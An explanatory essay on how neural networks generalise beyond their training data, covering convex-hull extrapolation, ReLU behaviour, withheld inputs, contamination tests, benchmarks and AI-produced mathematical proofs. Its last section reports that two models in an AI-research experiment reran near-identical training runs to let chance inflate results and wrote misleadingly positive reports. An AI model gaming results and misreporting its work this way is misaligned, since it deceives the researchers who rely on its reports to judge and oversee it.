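*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) found that neural networks almost never interpolate, in the geometric sense that a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training inputs. Many people had assumed that networks work well because they interpolate. The paper cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly inside if N is above it. The threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100, and would be about 10¹¹⁵ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

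A new point nearly always lies further out in some direction than the existing points, because a ball in many dimensions has almost all its volume near the surface. With 784 dimensions, 99.96% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) made the same observation and added that it applies even when training and test data come from the same source. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that checking whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points is useless with very few examples. The hull of two points in space is only a line segment, and a third point will practically never land on it.

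Images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested real ones. The share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images fell exponentially as they included more pixels, and was negligible long before they reached the full image. They then repeated the test on small random subsets of the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes internally for each picture.

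| Share of test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They conclude that networks in current use extrapolate, and that being outside the hull is therefore no sign that a network will do badly.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that new images can fall outside the convex hull of the training images even if real images vary in only a few ways, such as the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit. Having far fewer dimensions of variation than pixels doesn't prevent this if the variation follows a curve. On a circle, for example, a single number, the angle, specifies each point, but every point is outside the hull of any other points on the circle.

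*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) draws a different conclusion from that example, that the hull should be measured along the angle if the angle is what matters. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks with a last hidden layer of 128 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An autoencoder then learned to compress those 128 activations into a few numbers and restore them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original network's accuracy, and in these compressed coordinates the vast majority of test images were inside the hull.

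The compression might have created this result. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions place many corners of a cube inside the hull of the others, even though no corner of a cube actually lies there. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this concern, since the compressed numbers still contain what the network needs for its answer. But it also shows that an image can be inside or outside the hull depending on the coordinates, so neither result settles how a network handles that image.

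When each image was compressed to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell outside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly, and hull membership added little reliable information. The link between distance and accuracy was stronger in better networks. Bonnasse-Gahot takes this as evidence that networks interpolate and do best close to their training data.

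Distances in the last layer are measured between the network's own internal activities, so two photographs of frogs are close only if the earlier layers have already detected what they share. An image that the network misclassifies will tend to land between the clusters for the different classes, far from most training images. Closeness in the last layer is therefore partly a result of processing the image correctly, and how the earlier layers do that remains to be explained.

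### Straight lines beyond the data

Far enough from the training data, the design of the network decides what it outputs. A network with four ReLU units can approximate x² between −1 and 1:

f(x) = ½·max(0, x) + max(0, x − ½) + ½·max(0, −x) + max(0, −x − ½)

The network approximates x² with straight pieces that meet the curve at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and between −1 and 1 its error is never more than 1/16. But no unit changes the slope to the right of ½, so the last piece continues forever with a slope of 1.5. At x = 3 the output is 4 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it is 14.5 instead of 100. More units between −1 and 1 would improve the fit there, but would only bring the final slope closer to 2 and the output at x = 10 closer to 19.

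Nearly half of all 32-bit floating-point patterns represent numbers between −1 and 1, because so many of them encode tiny fractions. As a lookup table, this network is therefore close to the target on almost half its rows and wrong on nearly all the others.

A ReLU network has finitely many units, so its output must eventually become straight in every direction. Just outside the training data, however, some units could still add bends that no training example constrains. Xu and colleagues prove that networks trained in the ordinary way straighten out instead of continuing a curve. Along any line away from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as the inverse of the distance. The proof covers networks with one extremely wide hidden layer, which behave like a kernel method. In experiments with other widths and depths, the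 outputs also became almost perfectly straight soon after leaving the range of the data.

Trained ReLU networks failed to extend squares, cosines and square roots beyond the range of their training inputs. They could extend a sum of absolute values, which is linear in every direction from the origin, and they did well on weighted sums if the training inputs covered all directions. Changing the activation function changes which functions a network can extend. A two-layer network whose units square their input extended a quadratic function correctly, but a four-layer version failed because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

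Building the right operation into the network works for more complicated tasks too. The shortest distance to a town is the smallest sum, across its neighbours, of the shortest distance to the neighbour and the length of the road from there. If the network takes the minimum by design, it only has to learn the addition, which is a weighted sum that stays correct outside the training range. Xu and colleagues report that networks designed along these lines do well on maps larger than the training ones, and with longer roads. But the designer has to know which operation to include, so part of this success comes from the designer's knowledge of the task.

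### Withheld regions

Weighted sums also fail if the training data never vary in some direction. For example, if one input always has the same value in training, the data don't determine its effect. Xu and colleagues see the same problem in photographs that show camels only in deserts.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies the extreme case, in which training leaves out an entire part of the domain and testing includes it. Without further assumptions, nothing guarantees that a learner will generalise to that part, but each kind of learner has a bias towards particular answers there. For example, suppose the target is the product of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, and x₂ is always +1 in training. The functions x₁ and x₁x₂ then both fit the training data, but they give opposite answers when x₂ is −1.

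| x₁ | x₂ | In training | Target x₁·x₂ | Simplest fit, x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −1 |

Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so x₁ alone fits the training rows exactly. It has degree 1, whereas the target has degree 2, so a learner that fits the data with the lowest-degree polynomial will learn x₁ and be wrong on every withheld row.

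Other learners can do better or worse on the same data. Every function of the form c·x₁ + (1 − c)·x₁·x₂ fits the training rows. On the withheld rows, where x₂ is −1, it gives (2c − 1)·x₁, while the right answer is −x₁. The lowest-degree fit has c = 1 and outputs x₁, which has the wrong sign. A learner that minimises the sum of the squared coefficients reaches c = ½ and outputs 0, which favours neither sign. To get the sign right, a learner needs c below ½, so it must give the product more weight than x₁ for some reason other than low degree or small coefficients.

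A test set from the same source would not reveal the failure, because x₂ is +1 in all its examples and the lowest-degree learner scores 100% on them. Being close to the training data does not prevent the failure either. Each withheld row differs from a training row in only one input, but the two rows have opposite answers.

When Mingard and colleagues withheld a random half of a table from training, a preference for simple functions helped networks predict the withheld rows if the target was simple. Here, training leaves out a whole block of rows, and the same kind of preference causes the error. Good results on scattered unseen rows are therefore weak evidence of how a network will do on an unseen block.

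### Combinations of learned tables and longer inputs

Many unseen inputs are new combinations of familiar parts. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) tested whether networks can learn two lookup tables and then apply one after the other. Each table arbitrarily maps every three-bit string to another three-bit string. If g maps 001 to 110 and c maps 110 to 111, applying g then c maps 001 to 111. The network had to output both the intermediate result and the final one.

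Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 small recurrent networks, which read one character at a time and carry an internal state forward, on lookup tables with eight inputs each. The networks trained first on eight single tables, then on those together with combined tables, one for each of the 64 ordered pairs. The researchers withheld two inputs from each combined table, 128 in total. Most networks learned the training rows, but only about 2% got more than 80% of the withheld inputs right, and 0.75% got more than 90%.

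A network could fit the training data either by chaining the tables or by storing each combined result separately. Liška and colleagues trained the hidden layer to follow a code they had designed to track the steps, then trained the network's answers on single tables only. It got 96% of single and combined outputs right, so it had enough expressive power to chain tables. Without the designed code, success seemed to depend on accidents such as the order of the training examples. The networks had 60 recurrent units, so their failure rate is no guide to what today's language models can do. But the experiment can distinguish a network that has learned only the individual tables from one that has also learned to chain them, which a test on training rows can't.

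A network can fit all its training inputs and still fail on longer ones. Suppose a network learns parity, whether the number of 1s is odd, from all 14 strings of one to three bits. It might learn a table with four rows that gives the new parity for each combination of the parity so far and the next bit. Applying this table once per bit gives the right answer for a string of any length. Or it might count the 1s and store an answer for each count from 0 to 3. This also fits all 14 strings, but it has no entry for the four 1s in 1111.

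The networks for shortest routes resemble the first solution because they repeatedly apply the same small network at every town, so a larger map needs no additional parameters. Language models can fall between the two. Baeumel and colleagues, for example, found models that look only one digit ahead for a carry. A model that writes out intermediate results can avoid some of these limits because each step then resembles a short problem.

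### Ruling out stored answers

A researcher can choose which rows of a three-bit table to withhold from training, but it is hard even to find out whether a particular question was among the trillions of tokens used to train a language model.

One precaution is to test models on questions written after their training data were collected. In *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024), researchers repeated their test of two OpenAI models with a mathematics exam first published online in May 2024, after the models' reported knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The models can't have stored the exam's answer key, but they may have seen many similar exams, and a new question can be an old one with different numbers.

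Altering a well-known puzzle helps test whether a model has a method for solving it or has memorised the answer. If the model solves the original but fails when someone changes a name, a number or an irrelevant detail, it was probably relying on the familiar version. Success on the altered version is better evidence of a method, as long as the change affects the answer, because otherwise a model that always gives the familiar answer will also pass.

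Researchers can also search the training text for the answer, as Ruis and colleagues did with a sample of documents. Finding the answer shows that the model could have stored it, but doesn't prove that it did. Failing to find it is inconclusive, because the text may contain the answer in another language or in different words. Outsiders usually can't search, since most companies keep their training data private.

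### Elementary questions with repeated tries

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test combines newly written questions with altered ones, and the questions come in families of four close variants.

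The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with the best at 92.4%. Each of the five still succeeded at least once in every family.

Part of the fall occurs simply because several answers all have to be right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The figure for several answers is the relevant one for most uses, because a person who relies on a model asks it many questions.

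A repeated question uses the same row of probabilities in the underlying table, while a variant uses a different row. If a model had simply stored some answers and lacked others, it would tend to be right every time on some variants and wrong every time on the rest. The scores that Kelly and colleagues report don't separate inconsistency across repeats from failure on particular variants. They do show that the best models can produce right answers in every family, on questions that were not in their training data, but still get some of those questions wrong some of the time.

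Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A single figure for how well a model generalises would hide this difference.

Kelly and colleagues built the test to find weak spots, so the 86% score can't be used to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Leaving out the questions that every model already answered reliably exaggerates the overall error rate.

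### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are the most convincing test of whether a network can answer new questions, because no training text can contain their solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that, by Fortnow's count in *Open No More* (2026), solved 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Later that month OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard.

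The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition names three variables, for example "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true". The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ choices, which amounts to reading a lookup table from top to bottom. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than 0.

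*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm replaces cn in the exponent with a quantity of order n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every c, however small. A computer has checked a proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's models reached a similar result separately. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens.

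Each of those tokens came from a row of the model's table, and the row's input was the text in the context window, most of it written by the model itself. Practically all these rows must have been absent from the training data. They can't all have been right. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a mistake that the model could never recover from, a single line of argument of that length would avoid such a mistake less than once in a million attempts. Models that produce such proofs must therefore be able to abandon or repair failed attempts, even in texts that no one has written before.

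This is very strong evidence against the view that language models only return stored answers. It is weaker evidence against the view that they recombine what they have read, since Anthropic's paper has 92 references. Mathematicians also build on known techniques, though, and a procedure that combines such techniques into a correct proof of something new is generalising in every sense that matters for unseen rows of the lookup table.

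Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, from the settings in the algorithm's paper, that the algorithm tries every possibility whenever the input has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so in practice the algorithm will always search exhaustively, which amounts to reading a table from top to bottom. Its advantage over exhaustive search exists only when input size is unbounded, and the equivalence between networks and finite tables doesn't apply there. A finite network nevertheless wrote a proof that covers inputs of every size.

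Fortnow notes that the October release solved under 10% of the open problems that OpenAI's system tried, leaving more than 3,000 unsolved. This rate is remarkable because mathematicians had failed on every problem the system tried, but it doesn't tell us what share of a random set of hard questions such a system would get right. A computer can also check a proof, which it can't do for the results of most tasks, so one success among many attempts is enough. A system that succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000, and the checker will identify it. The same system would be useless to someone who asked once and couldn't check the answer. The proofs therefore show what the system's best attempts can achieve, but not how reliable its ordinary attempts are, which is what Kelly and colleagues measured.

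Predictions about what networks can't do have been unreliable in this area. In 2022 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers, and that a system able to fill in the details of his informal proofs was a long way off. He quotes this in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) and adds that he "failed to imagine" that models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years.

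### A training method the models had not seen

Results are less often clear-cut in machine learning research than in mathematics. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that was absent from their training data. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

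On a generous estimate, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Even that 15% seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make some results look better, and their reports gave a misleading impression of success. The researchers had to read the models' work to find the problem, whereas a proof checker would have rejected an invalid proof.

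A further test casts doubt on the interpretation that this result, in contrast to the proofs, was a failure on an unseen row. Newer models still fell short of the original result, although their training data probably included the paper on the human method and they showed signs of having memorised its details. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the original when Owen and Bye's colleagues gave it the full text of the paper.

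Knowing the answer therefore wasn't enough, and the method's absence from the training data can't explain all of the missing 85%. Some of it is due to the difficulty of carrying out a long experimental project, which would have affected a familiar method too. The experiment also covered only one invention, so it is a poor guide to how often models would succeed on others. A test that measured generalisation separately would have to compare the same model on seen and unseen methods that are equally hard to implement.
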